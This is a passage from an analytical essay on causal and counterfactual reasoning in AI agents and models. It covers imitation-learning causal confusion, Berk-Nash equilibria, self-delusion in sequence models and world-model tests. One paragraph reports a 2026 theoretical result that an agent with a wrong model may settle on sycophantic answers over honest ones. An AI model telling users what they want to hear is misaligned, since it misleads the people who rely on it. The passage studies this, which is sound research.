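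MuZero applies the same principle on a large scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that MuZero's training loss includes only rewards, values and policies, so the transitions have no target of their own. The survey calls this a "task-relevant misspecification". But *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model is unreliable for evaluating policies unlike those it was trained on, which limits how much planning can improve on the current policy. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favors actions to which the current policy already gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those. Counterfactual questions often concern actions that the agent would not have considered, which this protection does not cover.

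### Wrong graphs with correct averages

The economist Ran Spiegler asks a similar question about people in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* (2020), namely when the errors in an agent's estimates cancel out on average. His agent has unlimited data and a causal graph that may be wrong. The agent measures how each variable depends on its direct causes in the graph, and combines these measurements as if the graph were true. It then observes one variable and estimates the others, with some estimates too high and others too low.

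They do so for every possible process if and only if the graph is perfect, meaning that an arrow directly links any two variables that the graph treats as direct causes of a third. A chain is perfect in either direction. A graph with no arrows is also perfect, and it leads the agent to estimate every variable by its overall average.

One of Spiegler's examples, restated here with pumps, shows how an imperfect graph fails. Suppose pumps A and B share a power supply that is on half the time, so they always run together. Water flows if either pump runs, and a filter works if water flows and pump B is running. The operator can see only whether water flows. Her graph has arrows from both pumps to the water, and from the water and pump B to the filter, but no link between the pumps.

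Treating the pumps as independent, she expects at least one to run 3/4 of the time and pump B to run in 2/3 of those cases. So she puts the chance that the filter is working at 2/3 when she sees water and at 0 when she doesn't. Water actually flows half the time, so her estimate averages 1/3, although the filter works 1/2 of the time.

The pumps run together only because they share a power supply, so an arrow from pump A to pump B would be false. Adding it would still make the graph perfect and her estimates exactly right, but if she switched off pump A to stop pump B, pump B would keep running. Spiegler's guarantee covers estimates that someone makes after observing a variable, not after changing one. It also applies only to graphs in which, as he notes, observational data cannot determine the direction of any arrow.

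If all the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the errors cancel under any graph. Otherwise, someone else may be able to profit from an imperfect graph. Spiegler describes a firm whose product is good (1) or bad (0) with equal probability. A review's score is the product's quality, plus one point if the firm sponsored the review. Consumers know how often firms sponsor reviews but believe sponsorship is unrelated to quality. If sponsorship costs almost nothing, the firm does best by sponsoring about half the reviews of bad products and none of the good ones. This raises consumers' average estimate of quality from 1/2 to about 9/16, the most any strategy can achieve, so the wrong graph does limited damage in this example.

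### How far a wrong graph can exaggerate a correlation

Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2020), in *Cheating with Models*, look for a general limit. Their analyst wants two variables to appear strongly correlated and may choose which other variables to include and how to connect them. The analyst cannot alter the data, and the fitted model has to reproduce the distribution of each variable taken separately, a check that even a lay audience could make. If the variables are jointly normal, the true correlation is r and the model has n variables, then for almost every set of correlations the estimate is at most

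(cos(arccos r / (n − 1)))^(n−1).

With three variables, the worst case is a chain, x₁ → x₂ → x₃. The model estimates the correlation between x₁ and x₃ by multiplying the correlations of the two links. If x₁ and x₃ are actually uncorrelated, the squares of the link correlations cannot add up to more than 1, so their product cannot exceed 1/2. The analyst reaches this limit with an x₂ that depends equally on x₁ and x₃.

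For a true correlation of 0, the limit is 0.5 with three variables, 0.65 with four and 0.73 with five. It approaches 1 as the number of variables grows, reaching about 0.94 with twenty. So the result is reassuring only for very small models.

Real data can also come close to the three-variable limit. In World Health Organization figures, a country's urban population and its deaths from liver cancer have a correlation of 0.05. When Eliaz and colleagues inserted coal consumption between them, the model's estimate of the correlation rose to 0.43, compared with the formula's maximum of 0.525. The chain also has a plausible story, in which cities burn coal and coal causes cancer.

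Anyone who has data on both variables can expose the exaggeration by computing their correlation directly. But people often turn to a model because they lack such data. Eliaz and colleagues give the example of a company with a new drug. The company cannot yet know how the dose affects survival after ten years, but it can measure how the dose affects a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, and look up how that biomarker relates to survival. If it has many biomarkers to choose from, it can pick the one that makes the drug look best.

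### Small errors in chaotic systems

The case for good-enough models depends on small errors in a model having small consequences. This fails in chaotic systems, where errors soon have large consequences because they multiply from step to step, as they can in any long chain of predictions. Better measurement helps little. If every step doubles the error, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends a reliable prediction by only about ten steps.

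*When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues, 2025) tested what this does to counterfactuals. The researchers simulated two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations (a simplified description of convection in the atmosphere) and the Rössler equations, and, for comparison, a population that grows until it reaches a ceiling. From noisy observations, an algorithm estimated each system's hidden states, its parameters and the disturbances that had affected it. The researchers gave the algorithm the correct form of the equations, an advantage most real modellers don't have.

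The researchers then asked how each system would have developed from a different start. For the two chaotic systems, they changed one starting coordinate by 0.0001. They made predictions using the true parameters, the algorithm's best estimates, and random draws from the algorithm's range of plausible values. In the Lorenz system, the predictions diverged from the reference path after about 500 steps with the true parameters, 300 with the best estimates and only 10 with the random draws. Yet the algorithm had reconstructed the actual course of events accurately, so its good fit to what happened did not reveal that these predictions would fail. For the growing population, the predictions stayed close to the reference path, even though the researchers had doubled its starting size from 10 to 20.

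The figure of 500 steps is hard to interpret because Aalaila and colleagues computed the reference path without disturbances, while their predictions included the estimated ones. A true counterfactual would have kept the disturbances of the original run, so some of the gap between prediction and reference comes from the choice of reference. The drop from 500 steps to 300 and then 10 is better evidence because all three predictions were compared with the same reference. It suggests that even slightly wrong parameters can make a counterfactual prediction fail much sooner.

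A defender of imperfect models could reply that chaos makes only some predictions unreliable. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three months from now, but a forecaster can estimate the average rainfall for that month. A slightly wrong model of a chaotic system may likewise get long-run averages about right. That helps a planner who cares about averages, but not someone who wants to know whether a different decision would have prevented a particular storm.

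### Right on average, unknown for each patient

A model can correctly predict the effect of every action without identifying who benefits. In the earlier hospital example, treatment raises the recovery rate from 0.55 to 0.70. A trial could establish both rates, but not how many patients the treatment harms, meaning those who would recover without it but not with it.

The share of such patients, h, is at most 0.55, because they all recover without treatment. It is also at most 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, because none of them recover with treatment. The trial results also allow h to be 0, so the treatment could harm anywhere from 0% to 30% of patients. The share it helps is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15 larger than h, so it lies between 15% and 45%.

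Knowing how ill each patient is narrows the range to between 0 and 20%. Among mild patients, 80% recover without treatment and 10% (1 − 0.9) fail to recover with it, so treatment harms at most 10% of them. Among severe patients, the two figures are 30% and 50%, so it harms at most 30%. Each group makes up half of the patients, so the overall maximum is ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0.3 = 0.20.

| Share of patients who would recover | Least harm | Most harm, severity unknown | Most harm, severity known |
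|---|---|---|---|
| With or without treatment | 55% | 25% | 35% |
| Only with treatment | 15% | 45% | 35% |
| Only without treatment (harmed) | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| In neither case | 30% | 0% | 10% |

Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that such ranges are as narrow as the data allow, because every value inside them is compatible with everything one could observe. More information about the patients usually narrows the range, but it shrinks to a single number only if, within each distinguishable group, all patients have the same outcome under at least one option.

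Does a doctor need to know h? Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue that choosing treatments by how many patients they harm can lead in a circle. In their invented example, people with latent tuberculosis have three options, and the researchers rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

- Without treatment, 1/6 of patients die (1) and 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4).
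- With strong antibiotics, 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), and 1/2 recover with side effects (5).
- With weak antibiotics, 5/6 develop a less resistant form (3), and 1/6 recover without side effects (6).

Strong antibiotics give between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients a better outcome than going untreated. Weak antibiotics give between 1/2 and 2/3 a better outcome than strong ones. But going untreated is better than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6. A doctor who started with no treatment and always switched to the option that helps at least as many patients as it harms would move to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse than no treatment by the same rule. The average outcome is 3.5 for all three options, so a doctor who compared averages would consider them equally good and avoid this cycle.

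This is a good argument for basing the choice of a treatment on averages, which need no coupling. One problem with counting harmed patients, as Sawant and Stensrud point out, is that the count ignores how badly each is harmed. But some other settings still require individual counterfactuals. For example, a court cannot use an average to decide whether a drug killed a particular patient.

### Fairness under two causal graphs

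Some definitions of fairness also depend on what would have happened to one person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, for example another religion or ethnicity. If A is the group, X the other recorded facts and Ŷ the prediction, the requirement is

P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

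for every prediction y and every other group a′. The right-hand side is a counterfactual, so whether a prediction is fair depends on the causal model.

Suppose a bank scores applicants by income, and members of a religious minority earn 40,000 a year on average, while other people earn 50,000 on average. One explanation is that employers discriminate, so religion affects income. Another is that religion has no effect, but a larger share of the minority lives in a poor region where everyone earns less. The bank's records contain only religion and income, so they fit both explanations.

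Under the first explanation, an applicant from the religious minority who earns 40,000 would have earned 50,000 if she belonged to the majority. Scoring her on her actual income is then unfair, and the bank should add 10,000 to it before scoring. Under the second explanation, she would have earned 40,000 either way, so adding 10,000 would make the score depend on her religion.

| Score for a minority applicant | Gap if religion affects income | Gap if only region does |
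|---|---|---|
| Income | 10,000 | 0 |
| Income + 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Income + 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

No score that rises with income can be exactly fair under both explanations. Fairness under the second requires the bank to ignore religion, and fairness under the first would then require it to give incomes of 40,000 and 50,000 the same score. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) therefore propose training a predictor to be approximately fair under several causal models at once. The middle row of the table is such a compromise, with a worst gap half as large.

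Both explanations may also be partly right. If region accounts for a fifth of the difference in income and discrimination for the rest, adding 10,000 overcorrects by 2,000. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) presents tools for calculating how unfair a predictor could be if hidden confounding had at most a given strength. This fits the good-enough view, because a bank could accept a wrong graph if the largest possible unfairness were small. But the bank would still have to judge how strong the confounding might be, which it could not determine from its records.

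### Advice to a rejected applicant

A bank that refuses a loan may tell the applicant what she could change to get one. Suppose it approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 70,000, and she has an income of 40,000 and savings of 20,000. In the bank's causal model, people save half of any extra income. The bank therefore tells her to raise her income by about 6,700, which should add about 3,300 to her savings and bring the total to 70,000.

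If income and savings are correlated only because both depend on family wealth, earning more will not increase her savings. When she follows the advice and raises her income to 66,700, the bank will refuse her again. A bank that made the opposite mistake would tell her to earn 10,000 more when 6,700 would have been enough.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic Recourse under Imperfect Causal Knowledge* that nobody can guarantee that such advice will work without knowing the true structural equations. They suggest recommending actions that are likely to succeed across the equations that remain plausible. In this case, that would mean asking for a larger raise than the bank's best guess requires.

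The bank might never notice the error. To decide whom to approve, it only needs to know how applicants' current income and savings predict repayment, and whether one affects the other makes no difference to that prediction. The error matters to the applicant, who acts on the causal link between them.

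## Does acting on the world correct a wrong causal model or confirm it?

The rejected applicant discovers that the bank's advice was wrong by following it. An AI agent can discover an error in its own causal model in the same way, when a wrong prediction leads to a disappointing result, but only if the error affects something the agent actually does.

### An agent that withholds a good treatment

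Suppose an agent takes over the hospital with 1,000 patients on record. Doctors there treated mostly severe patients, so only 58% of treated patients recovered, compared with 70% of untreated patients. Yet 70% of all patients would recover if everyone were treated, and 55% if no one were. The agent ignores severity and never experiments. It adds each new case to the old records and gives every patient whichever option has the better average so far.

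The agent starts by withholding treatment and expects 70% of its patients to recover. But half of its patients are severely ill, compared with a fifth of the untreated patients in the records, so only 55% recover. After n new cases, the average for untreated patients is

(350 + 0.55n) / (500 + n),

which falls below 0.58 once n exceeds 2,000, four times the number of untreated patients in the old records. The agent then starts treating everyone, 70% of the new patients recover, and it has no reason to switch back. Acting has corrected the error, though treating those first 2,000 patients would have produced about 300 more recoveries. The agent still slightly underestimates the benefit, because its average for untreated patients stays at 0.58 when the true rate is 0.55.

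Now suppose only 40% of treated severe patients recover, instead of 50%. The treatment still helps both groups, and treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.65. In the records, however, only 160 + 90 = 250 of the 500 treated patients recovered, a rate of 0.50. The agent's average for untreated patients falls from 0.70 towards 0.55 but never gets as low as 0.50. The agent therefore never treats anyone, and 10 fewer patients in every 100 recover than if it treated everyone.

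| Recovery of treated severe patients | Treated patients in the records | Actual rate if nobody is treated | Actual rate if everyone is treated | When the agent starts treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.70 | After 2,000 patients |
| 0.47 | 0.556 | 0.55 | 0.685 | After 12,000 patients |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Never |

The agent discovers its mistake only if its preferred option does worse than the recorded average for the other one, so a very bad option is easier to abandon than a mediocre one. Treating some patients at random would also help. If the agent in the last row did this for one patient in ten, it would come to prefer treatment after about 4,100 patients.

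### Beliefs that fit the agent's own data

The agent that never treats has reached a state in which its belief justifies its behavior, and its behavior produces no data against the belief. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general definition of such states. For a single agent, let Q(y | x) be the true probability of result y after action x, and let Q_θ(y | x) be the probability according to a model with parameters θ. The agent considers only some values of θ possible, and the true process need not be among them. Let σ(x) be the share of occasions on which the agent chooses x. The misfit of θ is then

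K(σ, θ) = Σ_x σ(x) · E[ ln( Q(Y | x) / Q_θ(Y | x) ) ],

where the average E is over results Y that truly follow x. The behavior σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the agent can hold a belief about θ such that

- every action it takes is the best available according to that belief, and
- the belief gives weight only to values of θ with the smallest possible K(σ, θ).

In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the belief has to be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, any behavior they settle into is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

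Because σ(x) multiplies each term, the term for an action the agent never takes drops out of the sum. If the agent never treats, the best-fitting recovery rate without treatment is 0.55, but every recovery rate with treatment fits equally well. The agent can therefore keep believing that the recovery rate with treatment is 0.50, as in the old records. Treating everyone is also an equilibrium, in which the agent correctly believes that 65% will recover. The old records determine which equilibrium the agent reaches.

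This agent could have learned the truth by trying the treatment, since it considered the true rates possible. Esponda and Pouzo focus more on agents whose models exclude the truth, and who may not correct their mistakes even with constant practice. In one of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student's performance and then sees the next one. The two performances are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and her comments have no effect. But she believes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of her comment and some noise.

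If she criticises every below-average performance, those performances average −0.8 and the next ones average 0, so criticism seems to add 0.8. Praise seems to subtract 0.8, because the performances she praises average 0.8 and the next ones also average 0. She therefore starts to criticise good performances too, even though this does some harm to her reputation. If she counts that harm as twice the amount by which a performance exceeds the average, she ends up criticising everything below 0.88, or about 81% of performances. She still uses both comments regularly, but her choice depends on the performance, much as the doctors' choice depended on severity. If she chose by tossing a coin, she would see no average change after either comment.

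An agent may also abandon the right action because of what it learns from taking it. In another example, a seller can charge 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so she earns 68 at the low price and 20 at the high price. She believes that sales fall along a straight line, but she underestimates how steep the line can be. If she always charges 2, the line that best fits her sales predicts 10 units at the high price, which would earn 100, so she raises the price. If she always charges 10, the low price would earn more according to every line that best fits her sales. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 on 35 of every 36 occasions, and her predictions are wrong at both prices.

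Some wrong models do no harm. Under a progressive income tax, a worker who thinks every extra pound is taxed at the same rate can still work the ideal amount, because she learns the correct rate around her own income. A worker who mistakes the average rate for the rate on extra income works too much.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same framework to AI agents that can either answer honestly or tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). Let p_H and p_S be the true probabilities that the honest and the sycophantic answer succeed. An agent with a correct model settles on honesty whenever p_H exceeds p_S. With the wrong model studied in the paper, honesty is guaranteed only if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. If p_H is 0.9 and p_S is 0.6, for example, honesty is the better policy, but sycophancy could still be justified under the agent's wrong model. This is a theorem about an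 idealised agent, and it does not show how often this happens in trained systems.

### The brake light

An agent that learns by imitation may not detect that its actions turn out badly, because it learns what an expert did and not what happened as a result. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from a camera inside a car. The picture includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

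Copying the light can fit the recordings very well. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and the driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds. If the light follows the brake by one picture, a network that copies the light will be wrong only at the start and end of each stop, in 2 of 600 pictures. But when the network drives, it brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only after it brakes, so it never brakes. The rule also makes a wrong counterfactual prediction, that the driver would not have braked for a pedestrian if the light had been off.

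More information can therefore make a driver worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in a near-photorealistic driving game, in which one of two otherwise identical networks also received the car's past path:

| | With past path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
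| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network that predicted the recordings less accurately drove better on every measure, although the collision counts varied widely. De Haan and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the video game Pong, they printed that action on the screen as a small number. The network given the number predicted the expert's actions more accurately but scored lower when it played.

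To correct the error, they trained a single network that could act with any subset of its inputs hidden. Each choice of visible inputs is a hypothesis about what the expert responds to, so n inputs give 2ⁿ hypotheses. The network then acted with different subsets visible, and an algorithm estimated which inputs to keep based on the total rewards. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. Another method, which matches the expert's whole behavior, needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on Hopper.

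Asking the expert what to do in situations where the hypotheses disagreed also worked on these two tasks. DAgger, the standard method of querying an expert, needed hundreds of questions to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On the video games, playing for reward helped but expert queries did not. Both methods depend on inputs that separate causes from irrelevant signals. Mixing the inputs together in MountainCar lowered the reward after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165.

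Acting corrected these networks because they tried different hypotheses and received rewards or advice. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were simplified. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a more common form of the problem, in which a sequence of observations reveals the expert's past actions.

The brake light problem persists in newer systems, and removing one misleading signal may not be enough to fix it. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a flight controller that copied its last velocity command. When its designers withheld the command, it relied on the measured velocity instead. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies still act only on the current observation, and adding past observations often makes them worse. Copying is only one reason, since *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token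 Prediction* (2025) found that modern diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, make too little use of past actions.

Systems that learn goals from people can have a similar problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises experiments by Tien and colleagues in which systems learned rewards for three robot tasks from people's preferences between pairs of behaviors. Even with many comparisons, the learned reward could depend on features that had not caused the preferences.

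### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A sequence model, which predicts the next item from the previous ones, can act by carrying out its own predictions. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show that it may then treat its own choices as evidence about the world. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) analyses this error and the brake light example in one framework, as effects of hidden common causes.

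In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The model has learned from an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. The model lacks this information, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. In its training data, whenever the expert opened box 1, the prize was inside. If the model treats its own choice like the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, when the real probability is 1/2.

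Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. The two ways of updating are

- wrong: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- correct: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) describes how the expert's choice depended on what the expert knew. It doesn't belong in the update when the model made the choice without that knowledge. Ortega and colleagues write that one can learn only from the effects of one's actions, not from the actions themselves.

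This error can turn failure into encouragement. Ortega and colleagues consider a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose that the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Its belief that arm 3 is the best should fall from 1/5 to

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 · 0.75) = 1/13.

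With the extra factor, it rises to

0.6 · 0.25 / (0.6 · 0.25 + 4 · 0.1 · 0.75) = 1/3.

The failure makes arm 3 three times less likely to be the best arm, relative to any other arm, but the model's own choice makes it six times more likely. After a second failure on the same arm, the model's belief that arm 3 is best reaches 1/2. Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs with the wrong update and three with the correct one. With the wrong update, two of the three runs settled mainly on a bad arm. With the correct update, all three came to choose the best arm almost every time. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains the pattern.

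The hospital agent wrongly predicts 0.58 for treated patients for the same reason. It takes the decision to treat as evidence of severity. That was reasonable when doctors made the decision, but an agent that ignores severity when deciding whom to treat learns nothing about a patient from its own choice.

A language model's own words can mislead it in the same way, because it learned from writers who knew things it does not. If it guesses that cheeseburgers are on a menu, it may then continue as though the guess came from someone who had read the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the conversation or surroundings reveal the hidden facts, and larger when that context is ambiguous. Training the model on a large amount of its own text would reinforce its errors.

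They also propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. The model acts, and an expert who knows the hidden facts says what the right action would have been at that point. Training then raises the probability of the expert's action but keeps the model's own action in the history. This teaches the correct update, but it needs an expert who can respond to situations the model creates. Recordings are not enough in general, even if they contain every possible sequence, because they leave out the hidden facts.

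### Does rewarding right answers entrench wrong reasoning?

Many AI systems learn from rewards for correct answers. Chang (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, argues that this strengthens wrong causal models whenever they happen to produce correct answers, a result Chang calls "aleatoric entrenchment." Chang proposes adding a penalty, called epistemic regret, for the gap between what a system predicts an action will do and what happens when it takes that action. For example, packages might often fall from red shelves because those shelves are near a busy loading dock. A robot that attributes the falls to the color might predict that 70% of packages on a red shelf will fall. If it puts packages on a red shelf far from the dock and only 10% fall, it receives a penalty even if its task is going well.

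If good reasoning and a shortcut always give the same answer, rewards based only on answers cannot distinguish them, but they don't necessarily favor the shortcut. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, a line of reasoning becomes more likely if it earns more than the average reward and less likely if it earns less. If both earn the same, training favors neither on average, though one may become more likely by chance. The claim that rewards strengthen the wrong model therefore needs experimental evidence.

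Chang's two experiments do not show whether acting on the world corrects or confirms a wrong causal model, because neither trains a model on rewards. In the first, language models judged whether a causal claim was valid in each of 1,360 short scenarios. The correct answer was always no. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly accepted 17.3% of the claims, GPT-4 Turbo 12.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.7% and GPT-5.2 3.7%. A Claude model, which the paper calls Sonnet 4.5 in one place and 3.5 Sonnet in another, accepted 0.9%. A program that rejected every claim would have scored perfectly, so the test cannot distinguish causal understanding from a general tendency to answer no.

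Some of the labels are also doubtful. In six scenarios, no model's answer matched the label, and Chang recommends that experts review three of them because the official explanation describes evidence for the claim it rejects.

The second experiment returned to the models' mistakes. One prompt asked whether the model was sure, and the other gave it the benchmark's own explanation of the error:

| Share of errors corrected | "Are you sure?" | With explanation |
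|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 77.6% |

Chang interprets the large gains for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 as evidence that criticizing a model's reasoning works where criticizing its answer fails. But the second prompt also said that the model's earlier evaluation was incorrect, which is enough to reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question. In a fairer comparison, both prompts would have said that the model was wrong, and only one would have included the explanation. Chang mentions a check on whether the prompts also overturned correct answers, but gives no figures. The results show that models often accept a correction someone else supplies, which Chang acknowledges is different from finding the error themselves.

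The proposed penalty would not correct the agent that never treats, either. Chang's proof that the penalty prevents entrenchment assumes that the agent's model wrongly predicts the result of some action and that the agent can compare that prediction with what happens. The hospital agent's only wrong prediction is about treatment, which it never gives. It predicts that 55% of untreated patients will recover, and 55% do, so its measured epistemic regret is zero. Another theorem, on learning the true effects of actions, requires the agent to keep trying every option.

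## What tests of video and physical world models find

Even if an agent tries every action over many events, it sees the outcome of only one action in each. In a simulator, researchers can restore the exact state of an event, including any hidden disturbance, and check what a different action would have done.

### Replaying a drive with a different action

Zhang and colleagues quote claims from developers of driving models, including that Vista has a "counterfactual reasoning ability" and that "our Drive-WM can generate counterfactual events". Zhang and colleagues also attribute related claims to Waymo, which simulated a recorded drive along a different route, and to Google DeepMind, whose Genie 3 lets users prompt events in a generated world.

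To test such claims, they built 186 cases in the CARLA simulator. In 60 of them a vehicle emerges from a side street, in 45 a vehicle cuts in, and in 81 the vehicle ahead brakes. Each case consists of three runs from the same start:

- In the factual run, the car with the camera follows its original path and the event happens.
- In the counterfactual run, the car speeds up, slows down or stops, and the event happens as before.
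- In the event-free run, the car makes the same change, but the other vehicle never begins its maneuver.

The runs last 2.5 seconds and are identical for the first 1.5 seconds. In a direct prediction, the world model receives the identical part and the car's new path, and generates the last second.

Zhang and colleagues score the result by what they call the recovered fraction. Let P be the counterfactual run, U the event-free run, and s(V, W) the similarity of two videos, which they measure with DINOv2, a network that turns images into lists of features. For a generated video V, let D(V) = s(V, P) − s(V, U). The recovered fraction is then

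(D(V) − D(U)) / (D(P) − D(U)).

The score is 0 for a video identical to the event-free run (U) and 1 for one identical to the counterfactual run (P). It is based on D, a video's similarity to P minus its similarity to U. For example, if P and U have a similarity of 0.90, then D(P) = 0.10 and D(U) = −0.10. A generated video with a similarity of 0.80 to P and 0.82 to U has a D of −0.02, so it scores (−0.02 + 0.10) / 0.20 = 0.4.

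The researchers tested Vista and a second model, DrivingWorld, and then gave both models evidence from the factual recording:

| Event | Vista, direct | Vista, with evidence | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emerges from side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Vehicle cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
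| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

To carry the evidence over, a program estimates each recorded pixel's distance from the camera, places the pixels as colored points in three dimensions, and works out how they would look from the camera's new position. The world model fills in whatever the recording does not show. Neither model needs retraining.

The direct method skips abduction, so its low scores do not imply that the models have a wrong causal graph. The scores also don't show that the models are otherwise sound. Neither model was trained on images in CARLA's style, and a blurred video that resembles both runs equally scores 0.5.

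The improvement is also weak evidence about the models. When Zhang and colleagues pasted the moved pixels into the direct prediction and skipped the model's completion step, the scores were already 0.68 and 0.67. The recording contained the missing information, and geometry was enough to recover most of it.

Another check found that the recovered fraction shows whether some vehicle emerged, but barely shows whether it was the right one in the right place. With one recorded frame used as evidence at a time, the score was 0.66 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld when the frame came from the right moment, and only 0.40 and 0.41 when it came from half a second earlier. Yet a frame from a different case with a similar event gave 0.62 and 0.64. A region-by-region measure of visual difference did separate the right case from the wrong one, more than doubling when the evidence came from the wrong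 case.

### Carrying a surprise over to another action

Moving recorded pixels can produce the counterfactual when the new action changes only the camera's view. If the action also moves an object, such as a boat in a hidden current, predicting the counterfactual requires a model of the object's motion. *Counterfactual World Models* derives a simple correction for this case.

Let s be the starting state, a the action, u the hidden disturbance and h the short time until the outcome. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, the outcome is

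Y(a) = s + h · v(s, a) + h · w(s, u) + terms of order h²,

where v is the effect of the action and w that of the disturbance. For another action a′ in the same event, w stays the same, so it cancels when we subtract:

Y(a′) − Y(a) = h · v(s, a′) − h · v(s, a) + terms of order h².

Changing the action therefore has almost the same effect in every event. A world model trained on factual data can learn the average effect, provided that the recorded actions cover the alternatives and did not depend on anything hidden from the model. If μ(s, a) is the model's prediction and y is the observed outcome, the corrected counterfactual is

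Ŷ(a′) = y + μ(s, a′) − μ(s, a).

Suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 m at full power and 5 m at half power. At full power it actually travels 12 m. If the extra 2 m is attributed to the current, the correction adds it to the half-power prediction, so the boat would have travelled 7 m at half power. This is abduction without explicitly estimating the current, because the surprise y − μ(s, a) already contains the current's effect.

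The correction is exact if changing the action has the same effect whatever the disturbance. Otherwise its error is the gap between the effect in this event and the average effect. To judge whether it helps, one can compute

ρ = Var(Y(a′) − Y(a)) / Var(Y(a′)).

The numerator of ρ is the correction's average squared error when the model's predictions are perfect. The denominator is the error of the best forecast that ignores the observed outcome. The correction therefore helps when ρ is below 1 and hurts when ρ is above 1. When separate forces noticeably affect the outcome, ρ shrinks in proportion to h² over short times h, so halving h cuts ρ to about a quarter.

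This is consistent with the relabelling theorem because the coupling comes from the assumption of separate forces, not from the data. The paper also proves that, among systems meeting its assumptions, no method with the same information can guarantee an error that shrinks faster as h decreases.

### How much the correction gains

The main experiments used simulations of a robot hand, a ball and cup, a robot arm and a container of liquid. World models learned from rendered images of about 8,000 episodes in each simulation, without any counterfactuals. The researchers then replayed events with different actions but the same disturbance to get the true counterfactuals, and measured how much of the variance in them each method explained. A negative figure means a method did worse than always predicting the average.

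| Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| World model without correction | 38–46% |
| True simulator, averaged over possible disturbances | 49–51% |
| Copying the observed outcome | 7–44% |
| Correction with an outcome from a different disturbance | −15% to 6% |
| Correction with the observed outcome | 86–96% |

The corrected models did better than a forecaster that knew the simulator perfectly but had not seen the outcome. The researchers had set the disturbances to cause about half of the variance, so the correction could improve predictions a lot. It would help less if the disturbances were weaker.

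The 86–96% figure also depends on a second network, trained on frames labelled with the true state, that converts image features into physical quantities such as joint angles. Applying the correction directly to the image features, which needs no such labels, gave 73–94%. In a fifth simulation, of an underwater vehicle, the corrected score was 71–74% with the standard amount of data and 90–94% with sixteen times as much.

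Better counterfactuals also led to better choices. In a test of hindsight planning, a planner saw the outcome of one action and received a goal that another action would have reached in the same event. It then chose an action, and the researchers replayed the event to see whether that action reached the goal. Planners using world models with the correction succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for planners using the same models without it. A planner that used the true simulator but ignored the observed outcome succeeded in 14–23%.

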